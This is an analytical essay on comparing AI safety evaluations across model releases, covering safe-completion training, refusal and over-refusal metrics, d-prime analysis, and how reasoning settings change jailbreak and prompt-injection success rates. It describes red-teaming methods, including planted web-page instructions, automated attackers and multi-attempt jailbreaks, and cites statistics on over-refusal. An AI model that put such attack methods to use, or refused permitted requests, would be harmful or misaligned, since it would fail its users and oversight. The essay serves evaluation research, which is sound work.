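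*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the reason for the change with two requests about igniting a firework material from a distance. Both ask for the same technical details, but one is worded like an engineering exercise and the other more bluntly. o3 answered the first in full and refused the second in one sentence. It had been trained to focus on the user's apparent intent, so neutral wording was enough to get the details. GPT-5 withheld the details even when the request was worded neutrally, but it pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the manufacturer.

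### The reward for a safe completion

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from sample answers that follow OpenAI's written policy. They take three forms: a full answer to a harmless request, a general answer without operational detail to a restricted one, and a refusal with a reason and some alternatives when no part of the request is safe. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers and other models score them. One score, *s*, measures safety from 0 (a severe or definite violation) to 1 (full compliance with the policy). The other, *h*, measures helpfulness on the same scale. The reward is

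*r* = *h* · *s*

For example, using invented scores, a complete but dangerous answer has *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but nearly useless, with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, so its reward is 0.1. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous part might have *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, so its reward would be 0.6.

Under this formula, an answer that breaks the rules slightly (*s* = 0.8) but is much more helpful (*h* = 0.9) earns 0.72, more than the fully safe answer. We should therefore expect this training to remove serious violations but leave some mild ones.

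OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. Previously, the model had to refuse any request that sought, or too closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Its response now depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. If asked how car thieves work, for example, it gives a broad overview of well-known methods. It still refuses users who state a harmful aim, even if the information they want is general enough to be allowed otherwise.

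### GPT-5 against o3

Yuan and colleagues tested the change on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. Because these models differ in many ways, they also trained a pair of smaller models meant to differ only in the type of safety training. An AI grader sorted the prompts by intent and judged the answers. Human reviewers also judged the answers to a subset of 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour.

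| | Controlled pair, refusal training → safe completions | o3 → GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, benign prompts | about the same | higher |
| Safety, dual-use prompts | higher | up 9 points |
| Safety, malicious prompts | about the same | up 10 points |
| Answers that human reviewers rated safe | 87% → 90% | 85% → 90% |
| How often reviewers found each model's answer more helpful | 30% vs 53% | 32% vs 56% |

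Safe completions probably don't explain the 10-point gain on malicious prompts, since the controlled pair shows no such gain. On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the controlled model with the new training was slightly less safe. GPT-5 was also more capable and had a different architecture and training data. Both comparisons do show a gain on dual-use prompts, where the theory predicts one.

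The new training also made the remaining failures milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so its lower percentage didn't come from just adding trivial violations.

On malicious prompts, safe answers from the controlled model gained more than one point on a four-point helpfulness scale. Much of that gain could come from longer refusals, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with some safety education scores 2.

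The human reviewers never saw OpenAI's policy, so their judgments are the best evidence that OpenAI didn't simply redefine "safe". They also rated a third fewer answers clearly unsafe in the controlled pair, and half as many in the production pair.

The difference was much smaller on known jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of unsafe answers to jailbroken prompts about non-violent crime was 0.5% for GPT-5 Thinking and 1.5% for o3. GPT-5's faster version, which also had safe-completion training, did no better than its predecessor, GPT-4o (6.6% against 6.3%). The base prompts are requests for plainly disallowed content, so the test reveals little about how the models handle the ambiguous requests that motivated the change.

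### Why counting refusals fails in both directions

A simple way to grade a safety test is to mark each answer as a refusal or not, often by searching for phrases such as "I can't help". Suppose a tester sends 100 dual-use requests to two hypothetical releases. The old one refuses 60 and answers 40 in full, and 20 of those answers contain dangerous detail. The new one refuses 30 and gives general answers to the other 70, and five of those contain dangerous detail. The share of requests answered has risen from 40% to 70%, but the share that produced dangerous detail has fallen from 20% to 5%. The first version of Mitra's Gemma study used this method, and most of the answers it counted as unrefused turned out to be harmless.

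The opposite error occurs when a refusal gives the user something harmful. In one case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the model refused to help coordinate fake social media posts but explained its refusal so thoroughly that the user could have learned how platforms detect them. A metric that counts refusals would score this as a success. Anthropic found that Opus 5 generally explains its refusals more than Opus 4.8 does, and considers this an improvement despite such lapses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that trains models to add explanations and safer alternatives, so graders will probably see more answers like this.

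Measurements of over-refusal have the same problem. GPT-5's reply about fireworks opens with "Sorry", so a phrase search would count it as a refusal, even though a licensed professional could use much of it. The same search would count a vague answer that avoids the question as help. If a developer trains a model to replace refusals with vague answers, the model's measured over-refusal rate will fall, but users will get no more help than before.

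OpenAI's metric, "not_unsafe", doesn't count refusals. Instead, a grading model checks whether each answer broke the relevant policy, whether or not it was a refusal. But the score then depends on whether the test matches the policy on what is allowed. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced one poor score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, which its policies permit. A yes-or-no metric also doesn't show how severe a violation is. The faster version of GPT-5 did significantly worse than GPT-4o on sexually exploitative content, and OpenAI's researchers had to read the answers to conclude that the violations were minor.

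### Claude Opus 5 and flaws in source code

For Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic made its policy change in the filter. It reused Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers with one exception, which lets any user ask Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The classifiers still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. Attackers need those searches more often because they usually lack the source code.

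A test written for Fable 5 might contain 100 security requests, 40 of which ask the model to find flaws in source code. If Fable 5's classifiers block 95% of both kinds of request, they stop 95. If Opus 5's classifiers allow all 40 source-code requests and still block 95% of the other 60, they stop 57. The block rate would fall from 95% to 57%, and someone who read it as a robustness score would report a serious regression. A tester who ran both models without classifiers would not see this change.

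Anthropic reports that Opus 5's classifiers catch nearly as many harmful cyber requests as Fable 5's, and far more than those of earlier models such as Opus 4.8. Its automated attacker had a similarly low success rate against the safeguards on Opus 5 and Fable 5. Presumably these tests leave out source-code searches, since Anthropic no longer counts them as harmful. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expects about 85% fewer interventions on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. In September, Anthropic allowed source-code searches on Fable 5.1 too.

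The new rule permits work that Opus 5 does very well. In Anthropic's test on open-source software, Opus 5 found at least a crash in 79.4% of targets, compared with 38.5% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for the more restricted Mythos 5. It was much weaker than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into complete exploits (four against 13). Anthropic argues that searching source code mostly helps defenders. Someone who disagrees could reasonably keep the old test and call the result a regression, but they would be objecting to Anthropic's policy rather than to a weakness in its classifiers.

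### A moved threshold or worse judgement?

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, offers a way to separate these two changes. Suppose a model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses when the score passes a threshold. Harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. Moving the threshold changes how often the model refuses both kinds. Only a change in the overlap makes it better or worse at telling them apart. The distance between the two groups, in standard deviations, is called *d*′ ("d-prime"):

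*d*′ = *z*(share of harmful requests refused) − *z*(share of harmless requests refused)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(95%) is about 1.64. The three releases below are invented.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release A | 95% | 5% | 3.29 |
| Release B | 90% | 2% | 3.34 |
| Release C | 90% | 5% | 2.93 |

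Releases B and C both comply with twice as many harmful requests as Release A. In Release B, almost all of the increase comes from a higher refusal threshold. If Release A's threshold rose until it refused only 2% of harmless requests, it would refuse about 89% of harmful ones, nearly the same as Release B. Release C is worse than Release A at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests can't distinguish B from C, which is a good reason to report over-refusal next to every attack success rate.

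The calculation assumes that suspicion varies along a single scale, that the scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width, and that both releases face the same requests. It also treats every answer as either a refusal or full compliance, but safe completions can fall between the two. With only 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests per release, the difference in *d*′ between A and C has a margin of error of nearly 0.6, which is larger than the difference itself. A tester would need about 500 of each to detect the difference.

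We can do a rough calculation for real models using Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, if we count any harmless response to a harmful request as a refusal.

| | Harmful responses | Over-refusals | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, API | 2.54% | 0.35% | 4.65 |
| Opus 5, API | 3.66% | 0.09% | 4.91 |
| Opus 4.8, claude.ai | 1.21% | 0.55% | 4.80 |
| Opus 5, claude.ai | 1.46% | 0.47% | 4.78 |

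Through the API, Opus 5 gave harmful responses 44% more often than Opus 4.8. It also refused far fewer harmless requests, so by this measure its judgement had not got worse. The claude.ai system prompt moved Opus 5 in the other direction, cutting its harmful responses by 60% and making over-refusals five times as common, with little change in *d*′. (Extended thinking, always on for Opus 5 in the app but not through the API, may again explain part of that shift.)

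These values of *d*′ depend on the far tails of the curves, where the assumption of a normal distribution is least reliable. Using one threshold for all subjects is also too simple. Anthropic traces Opus 5's weaker API result mainly to illegal drugs and disordered eating, where it sometimes gave more practical detail than it should have. Its judgement may have got worse on those two subjects and better elsewhere.

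### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In July 2023, many people read a study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of the model. On one task, saying whether a number was prime, the June version did far worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They argued that the model's behavior had changed, but that the study offered no evidence of a lost ability. A test made up only of primes can't distinguish a change in behavior from a loss of ability, and neither can a test made up only of harmful requests.

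Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, and the June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite (the paper gives 99.7%, an addition error). So the March version could do more than guess "prime". Most of the disagreement between the two teams comes from how they chose their composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with factors below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, which makes more than half of them even. The March version could apparently recognise easy composites but not hard ones, so Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that all the models were "equally awful" was too strong.

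They were still right about the main point. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The March version provided it, and its answers averaged 638 characters, while the June version's averaged four characters. When the researchers asked for only a yes or no, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the 33-point drop came from the June version no longer writing out its reasoning. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that slightly different prompts were needed to bring the ability out.

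The coding result is an even clearer case. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, they found that the share passing the tests had risen from 52% to 70% between the two versions. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, one of the researchers, said it was very hard to tell whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

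The safety results in the same study are also ambiguous. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, and with a well-known jailbreak the rate fell from 78% to 31%. These drops may reflect better protection or a greater reluctance to answer in general, since its response rate on ordinary opinion polls also fell, from 97.6% to 22.1%. Without a matching set of harmless questions on the same subjects, we can't tell how much its judgement improved.

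A difference between versions should also be larger than the difference between repeated runs of the same version. Chen and colleagues checked this for GPT-3.5, which changed 27% of its poll answers between March and June but at most 7% when they ran the same version twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews this and several later studies of changing behaviour, and finds that none reports the smallest change it could have detected.

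### Is the threshold part of the disposition?

One could object that this reasoning is too lenient on developers. A model that answers 10% of harmful requests has a different disposition from one that answers 5%. If OpenAI trained that difference into the weights, the model itself has changed, even if it can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

This is correct, and for some purposes it is decisive. A regulator who worries about biological weapons should care that harmful answers doubled, even if *d*′ stayed steady. Suppose Releases A and B each receive a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Release B gives 50 more harmful answers than Release A and refuses about 30,000 fewer harmless requests. That tradeoff may be excellent if the harmful requests are about shoplifting and terrible if they are about pathogens. A change in a model's behaviour can also harm users. Narayanan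 and Kapoor noted, in discussing GPT-4, that an application that depends on the old behaviour breaks whether the new model lacks the ability or merely needs a different prompt.

The threshold matters less to somebody who wants to know whether a training method improved the model's judgement. A developer can easily move a threshold in either direction, as Anthropic did with its system prompt, but that can't increase *d*′. When the threshold is in a classifier, as with Opus 5 and source code, moving it doesn't change the model's disposition.

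Neither reading helps if the definition of "harmful" changed between the two measurements. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, the success criteria *s* then differ, so the two rates estimate different things. The remedy is to grade both releases' answers under both policies. If the new release does better under both, the improvement doesn't depend on the policy change. If it does better only under the new policy, the developer has mainly changed what it counts as harmful.

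Outsiders often lack the information to do this. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that the GPT-5 system card doesn't identify which dated version of the model OpenAI tested, and that an outsider can't determine which revision of the usage policies applied to it. The default model in ChatGPT, GPT-5 Instant, changed again within two months. When OpenAI compared the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions, it also created new test sets for the launch. Extending the August results would have required OpenAI to run the old tests on the October model or the new tests on the August model.

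## The same model with more or less reasoning

A tester who knows a model's exact version and the policy behind it still has to decide how much the model should reason before it answers. Many current models can write out their reasoning first, and users can often choose how much. In 2026 a safety researcher tested one jailbreak on 23 models, using 179 requests for help with weapons, explosives or hacking. Where possible, the researcher ran the requests twice on each model, once with reasoning set to high and once with it off or as low as the developer allows. Another AI model graded the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer got full marks for specific, convincing help.

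The jailbreak worked on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 99.4% of the time with reasoning off and 23.5% of the time with reasoning on. The researcher also tested the next release, Kimi K3.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | about 20% | 0% |

Turning reasoning on lowered K2.5's rate by 76 points. Replacing K2.5 with K3, with reasoning off for both, lowered it by about 79, so the setting mattered nearly as much as the release. A tester who compared K2.5 with reasoning to K3 without it would have seen almost no progress, while one who compared K2.5 without reasoning to K3 with it would have reported a fall from nearly 100% to zero.

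Each figure comes from a single run, but with 179 requests the margin of error on the 23.5% is only about six points. Reasoning made the Gemini 3 and 3.1 models safer but the Gemini 2.5 models less safe. Under the jailbreak, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26 of the 29 hacking requests without reasoning and 19 with it.

### Why thinking can help or hurt

A model with safety rules has to work out whether a request breaks them, and it can use reasoning to do so. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) say that to respond safely under attack, a model must be able to tell instructions from other text, have rules to follow, know those rules, and be able to apply them to the case in front of it. They claim that extra reasoning helps only with applying the rules. They compare the model to a judge, who may apply a clear law better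 with more time but still has to deal with any loopholes in it.

Reasoning also gives the model a chance to detect a disguised request. At least 86% of Kimi K3's reasoning traces (the text of its thinking) explicitly labeled the prompt a jailbreak attempt.

However, an attacker can steer the reasoning too. The Gemini 2.5 models seemed to accept the jailbreak immediately and then use their extra thinking to give more harmful detail. Only answers with full marks counted as successes, so more thorough answers could have raised the success rate even if the models were no more willing to help.

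The trace may also contain harmful content that the final answer leaves out. This risk grows with the length of the trace, just as it grows with repeated attempts. If each token (a word or part of a word) has a one in 10,000 chance of adding something harmful, the chance of harmful content somewhere in the trace is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

The reasoning setting can also affect the filter. Meta's filter for Muse Spark 1.1 blocked 114 of the 179 jailbreak prompts with reasoning off and all 179 with it on. The researcher took this as a sign that the filter checks the model's reasoning. If so, turning reasoning on changes the filter's input as well as the model's answers, and a tester can't attribute the whole difference in results to the model.

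### OpenAI's experiments and the reply

Zaremba and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. More reasoning protected the models very well on tasks where it was clear whether the attack had succeeded. In one such task, the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions to output a particular word. The attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings as reasoning increased.

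The models became steadily more robust with more reasoning when tested on 60 harmful prompts with a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks. But an automated attacker that could rephrase each request up to 25 times succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and OpenAI's policy. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from the request, so the model could give general information without breaking OpenAI's rules, and the grader would still count a success. This may well be the reason, but it means the test can't show whether reasoning protects against an attacker that adapts.

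They also had 40 human testers attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. The testers found 20 working prompts at each level, and the team then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts from the other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

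The number of attempts doubled from the lowest level to the highest. If every attempt at a level had the same chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio would run from about 1.1 to 3.9, so more reasoning probably helped, but by an uncertain amount. The middle three levels are indistinguishable.

The success rates of the replayed prompts probably exaggerate the benefit of more reasoning. The prompts replayed at the lowest reasoning level had all succeeded against the model at a higher level, while those replayed at the highest level had succeeded only at a lower one. An attack built on a well-defended target may work unusually well on a weaker one, as in Xu and colleagues' transfer tests.

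Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, responded with tests on 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning directly, from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the limit they made it answer, and if it stopped early they prompted it to continue. These are some of their results, as approximate shares of attacks resisted:

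| Attack, and the text graded | Model | 100 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, final answer | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% |
| Extracting a secret, final answer | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% |
| Harmful requests, final answer | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% |
| Prompt injection, reasoning trace | R1-Qwen-14B | 90% | under 20% |

Despite the study's sceptical title, its results for final answers mostly match OpenAI's. More reasoning helped against prompt injection, where the model had explicit instructions to ignore other commands, but made little difference to how the model handled harmful requests.

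Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the decline in the last row has little practical importance for prompt injection, because the attacker usually wants to change the final output. It matters more for harmful requests, where the reasoning trace might contain usable instructions. Their measure of robustness to these requests fell by 20% to 40% when they graded the trace. The decline also matters if a model can use tools while it reasons, because it could take a harmful action before giving its final answer. In a simulation of this, one model's resistance fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

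Neither study explains why reasoning helped Kimi K2.5 so much. One possible reason is that Wu and colleagues mostly used simple attacks, so the model had less disguise to see through. Their shortest setting also allowed 100 tokens of reasoning, and the first few sentences may provide most of the benefit.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when an attack resembles the model's training data, and so adds the most robustness to models that are already robust. If so, the gap between an old release and a better-trained new one should grow as testers allow more reasoning. The two Gemini generations fit this pattern. Kimi K2.5 doesn't fit it well, since it had almost no resistance to the jailbreak without reasoning and improved greatly with it.

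Sorting one model's answers by length can make reasoning look harmful when it isn't. Zaremba and colleagues found that, at every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical ones. Similarly, the 42 answers in which Kimi K2.5 still complied used about 2.5 times as much reasoning. Hard cases may both take more reasoning and more often end in compliance. Testers should therefore compare reasoning settings on the same requests, rather than long answers with short ones.

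### Standard and extended thinking in Claude

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), released with Claude Opus 4.1, gives separate results for standard mode and extended thinking, in which the model reasons for longer. The tests used single requests in English.

| | Harmful responses, standard | Harmful responses, extended | Over-refusals, standard | Over-refusals, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
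| Opus 4 | 3.12% | 2.33% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Opus 4.1 | 1.55% | 0.94% | 0.13% | 0.04% |

With extended thinking, Opus 4 gave 25% fewer harmful responses and Opus 4.1 gave 39% fewer. Over-refusals did not rise, so the models don't seem to have become safer just by refusing more requests in general. The effects are small, though. Only the drop in harmful responses for Opus 4.1 is larger than its margin of error, and only slightly.

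The comparison between the two releases also depends on the mode. Opus 4.1 gave harmful responses half as often as Opus 4 in standard mode and 60% less often with extended thinking. The improvement would have been 3.3-fold if only the new model had used extended thinking, and 1.5-fold if only the old one had.

Anthropic's overall figure averages both modes, which creates another problem when a later model always thinks. Opus 4 averages 2.73%. A new release that behaved exactly like Opus 4 with extended thinking would score 2.33%, so it would look 15% better with no change in behavior. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with older Sonnet and Opus models mixed modes in this way.

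### Settings that testers can no longer match

Anthropic introduced an "effort" setting with Claude Opus 4.5. Most of its current models have five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The setting affects everything the model writes, including its answer and tool calls.

A separate setting controls whether the model thinks before it answers. According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, newer models use the effort level as a guide when deciding whether and how much to think for each request. They almost always think at high effort, but skip thinking for simple tasks at low effort.

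Anthropic's *Thinking* lists which models let developers turn thinking off through the API. The answer has changed twice in recent Opus releases.

| | Thinking, if the tester sets nothing | Can the tester turn it off? | Default effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | off | yes | high |
| Opus 5 | on | only at high effort or below | high |
| Opus 5.5 | on | no | medium |
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | on | no | high |

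Suppose a tester wrote a script for Opus 4.8 that doesn't set thinking or effort, and later changed only the model's name. On Opus 5, the script would run with thinking on, a change that Anthropic's *Migration guide* warns developers about. On Opus 5.5, thinking would stay on, but effort would drop to medium.

The tester could compare Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 with thinking off for both, but couldn't make that comparison with Opus 5.5. Someone using the Claude app couldn't make it with Opus 5 either, because the app doesn't let users turn that model's thinking off, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*.

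Fixed thinking budgets don't solve the problem either. Opus 4.5 supports them but not adaptive thinking, while Opus 4.7 and later models support adaptive thinking but not fixed budgets. Opus 4.6 supports both, so a tester could run it both ways to estimate how much the change of method affects the results.

OpenAI seems to have moved in the opposite direction, toward letting developers turn reasoning off. According to the documentation for Docker's agent software, older OpenAI reasoning models keep reasoning internally even when a developer sets the thinking budget to "none", but from GPT-5.6 on, that setting turns reasoning off. Two tests labelled "no reasoning" could therefore differ in whether the model reasoned.

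A model may sometimes answer without thinking even if users can't turn its thinking off. If a developer forces Fable 5 to call a tool, its response begins with the tool call and contains no thinking. Anthropic no longer allows forced tool calls on Fable 5.1, because they would skip the thinking. An agent test that relied on forced tool calls would have measured Fable 5 without reasoning, and would not run on Fable 5.1.

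The releases also differ in how much of the model's thinking a grader can read. When thinking is on, Anthropic's API returns a summary of the thinking by default for Opus 4.6 and earlier models, but not for Opus 4.7 and later ones. A grader who checks everything the API returns could therefore find harmful content in the older model's thinking but miss similar content in the newer model's.

### What "the same effort" means

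A tester could match the effort of two releases by effort label, by number of thinking tokens, by cost, or by using each release's default. These rules can give opposite results. In the invented example below, Release A defaults to high effort, where its success rate is 20%. Release B, the newer model, thinks for longer at high effort, costs half as much per token, and defaults to medium.

| Matching rule | Thinking tokens, A | Thinking tokens, B | ASR, A | ASR, B | More robust |
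|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same label (high) | 2,000 | 6,000 | 20% | 14% | B |
| Same number of tokens | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 24% | A |
| Same cost | 2,000 | 4,000 | 20% | 18% | B |
| Each release's default | 2,000 | 1,500 | 20% | 26% | A |

Effort labels are the easiest to match, but they don't mean the same thing across releases. Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each effort level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. It also describes Sonnet 5 at medium effort as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high effort.

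Anthropic reports how many thinking tokens each response used, so a tester can run several effort levels and estimate the success rate at a given average token count. This looks more objective, but how long a model thinks depends partly on how it handles the attack. A model that spots a jailbreak at once may refuse after a few sentences, and it would be odd to raise its effort until it thought as long as a model that was slower to notice. Matching models by how much they think on a shared set of harmless tasks would avoid this, though it would not guarantee equal thinking under attack.

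Comparing models at equal cost makes sense for a buyer with a fixed budget. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens and Opus 5 at $25, so the same money buys 25% more reasoning and text from Opus 5.5. But as with an attacker's budget, a price cut would change the result.

The default reasoning settings are probably the best guide to the robustness most customers get, since many people never change them. They are also the right choice for testing prompt injection, where the person under attack or the product's developer chooses the setting.

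Jailbreaks are different because the attacker is the user. An attacker using the API can pick whichever reasoning setting works best, so the relevant figure for a regulator is the highest success rate at any available setting. Removing the option to turn reasoning off can therefore make a closed service safer even if the weights stay the same. It protects open-weight models much less, because anyone running the model can cut its reasoning short.

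A researcher who wants to know whether training improved the model should test both releases at several reasoning levels and publish all the results. If the new release at its worst setting beats the old one at its best, it doesn't matter which settings are matched. Anthropic tested Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 in two modes each. Opus 4.1 gave harmful responses 1.55% of the time in its worse mode, compared with 2.33% for Opus 4 in its better mode, a gap slightly larger than the margin of error. Kimi K3 comes close to meeting this standard, with about 20% against 23.5% for K2.5, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

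Output limits can bias even a carefully matched comparison. In Anthropic's API, the limit covers both the thinking and the answer, so a model at high effort may reach it before finishing the answer. A grader who sees a partial or empty answer will probably record a failed attack. Raising effort without raising the limit can therefore lower the attack success rate for reasons unrelated to safety, so testers should count cut-off answers separately.

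Claude models also tend to make fewer tool calls at lower effort. In a test, an agent that opens fewer web pages may come across fewer hidden instructions, and so look more resistant to prompt injection than it is.

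## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report in their system cards

Most published robustness figures come from system cards (Google calls its version a "model card"), and each developer chooses its own tests, settings and metrics. In early 2026 the technology site VentureBeat compared what three developers' cards disclosed about prompt injection. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 was the most detailed, with success rates for several kinds of agent, for up to 200 attempts, with and without safeguards. Attacks on a coding agent in a constrained environment never succeeded. Against an agent that works through a graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but didn't break them down by kind of agent or number of attempts. Google's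 card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without giving such rates.

VentureBeat also cites an outside test of GPT-5.2 by Promptfoo, in which the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker had several turns. This result is not comparable to the nearly identical 78.6% for Opus 4.6, which is for prompt injection over 200 attempts.

### The newer cards

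OpenAI has since disclosed much more. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results by number of attempts and includes confidence intervals for its fixed set of jailbreaks. Google had changed less by February 2026, when Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* card still reported only changes from the previous model.

| | Claude Opus 5 vs Opus 4.8 | GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Gemini 3 Pro |
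|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Share of harmful answers: 3.66% vs 2.54% (API) | Share of safe answers to deliberately hard requests | Change in score on automated tests |
| Jailbreaks | Success of an automated attacker against the cyber classifiers | Share of fixed prompts refused; share of cases that survive *n* adaptive attempts | No red-teaming results among the scores |
| Prompt injection, within 15 attempts | 2.0% vs 5.5% | 8.5% vs 27.0% | No such rate in the Gemini 3 card |

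The Google column describes the company's practice in February. Google has since released Gemini 4 Argon, whose card it updated on 13 October, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

The figures in the last row come from the same number of attempts, but they would show that Opus 5 is four times as robust as Astra only if the attacks were also the same and the safeguards and reasoning settings were similar. OpenAI's figure is for a version of Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests with safeguards off and does not state the reasoning setting it used for them, although it reports many of its alignment results at maximum effort.

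Even within the Astra card, the size of the improvement depends on the test. On OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the share that succeeded fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On Gray Swan's benchmark of 1,810 attacks, the share that succeeded fell by a factor of about three, from 27.0% to 8.5%.

The extra attempts don't obviously explain this. If attempts were independent, at OpenAI's internal rates at least one of 15 would succeed 44% and 3% of the time, still a 14-fold gap. The choice of attacker seems a more likely reason. OpenAI used GPT-Red, its automated attacker, both to train Astra and to test it internally, while Gray Swan's attacks come from its own arenas. The 18-fold figure may mostly reflect how well Astra resists the kind of attack it was trained against.

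OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks has a different bias. Attacker models wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expects lower refusal rates from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which helps to show that Astra did more than learn to recognise GPT-Red's style. The bias remains, though, because the held-out attacker presumably targeted the older models too. If the refusal rates OpenAI announced for cybersecurity come from this set, part of the gap between Astra and Sol arises because Astra faced attacks written for other models, which is also why replayed attacks failed on Gemma.

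The card's adaptive test, which gives the attacker several turns, is better evidence. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, and the attackers were quite different from those in its training.

Both jailbreak tests leave out the production safeguards, which affects how OpenAI's progress looks over time. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI significantly improved the classifiers around the model, and for Astra it put more work into the model's own refusals. Tests of the model alone would therefore miss most of the GPT-5.6 improvement and capture most of the Astra improvement. Tests of the deployed system might show steadier progress.

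For one test, OpenAI now publishes results with and without a safeguard, a written policy on when models should ask for confirmation. The test measures how often models working in simulated office software do something unintended, such as making an unauthorised purchase. Without the policy, Astra did so in 3.4% of cases and Sol in 18.8%. With the policy, which users get by default, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%, so Sol's rate fell from more than five times Astra's to less than three times.

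Anthropic compares Opus 5.5, from September, with Opus 5, and whether the newer model is "more robust" depends on how the different tests are weighted. Opus 5.5 did slightly worse on single harmful requests. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. When run as an agent without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, though Anthropic adds that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

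OpenAI published its next card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", so Astra's earlier gains did not simply continue. A test run after that adjustment would measure the combined effect of the weaker resistance and the stricter boundary.

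### Why "40% fewer violations" can't be compared with "1.2% ASR"

Suppose one developer reports "40% fewer violations than before" and another reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.2%. The first figure compares two rates without giving either, so readers can't tell what the new model's violation rate is.

| Old violation rate | New rate after a 40% drop | Compared with 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.3% | a quarter as high |
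| 2% | 1.2% | equal |
| 20% | 12% | ten times as high |

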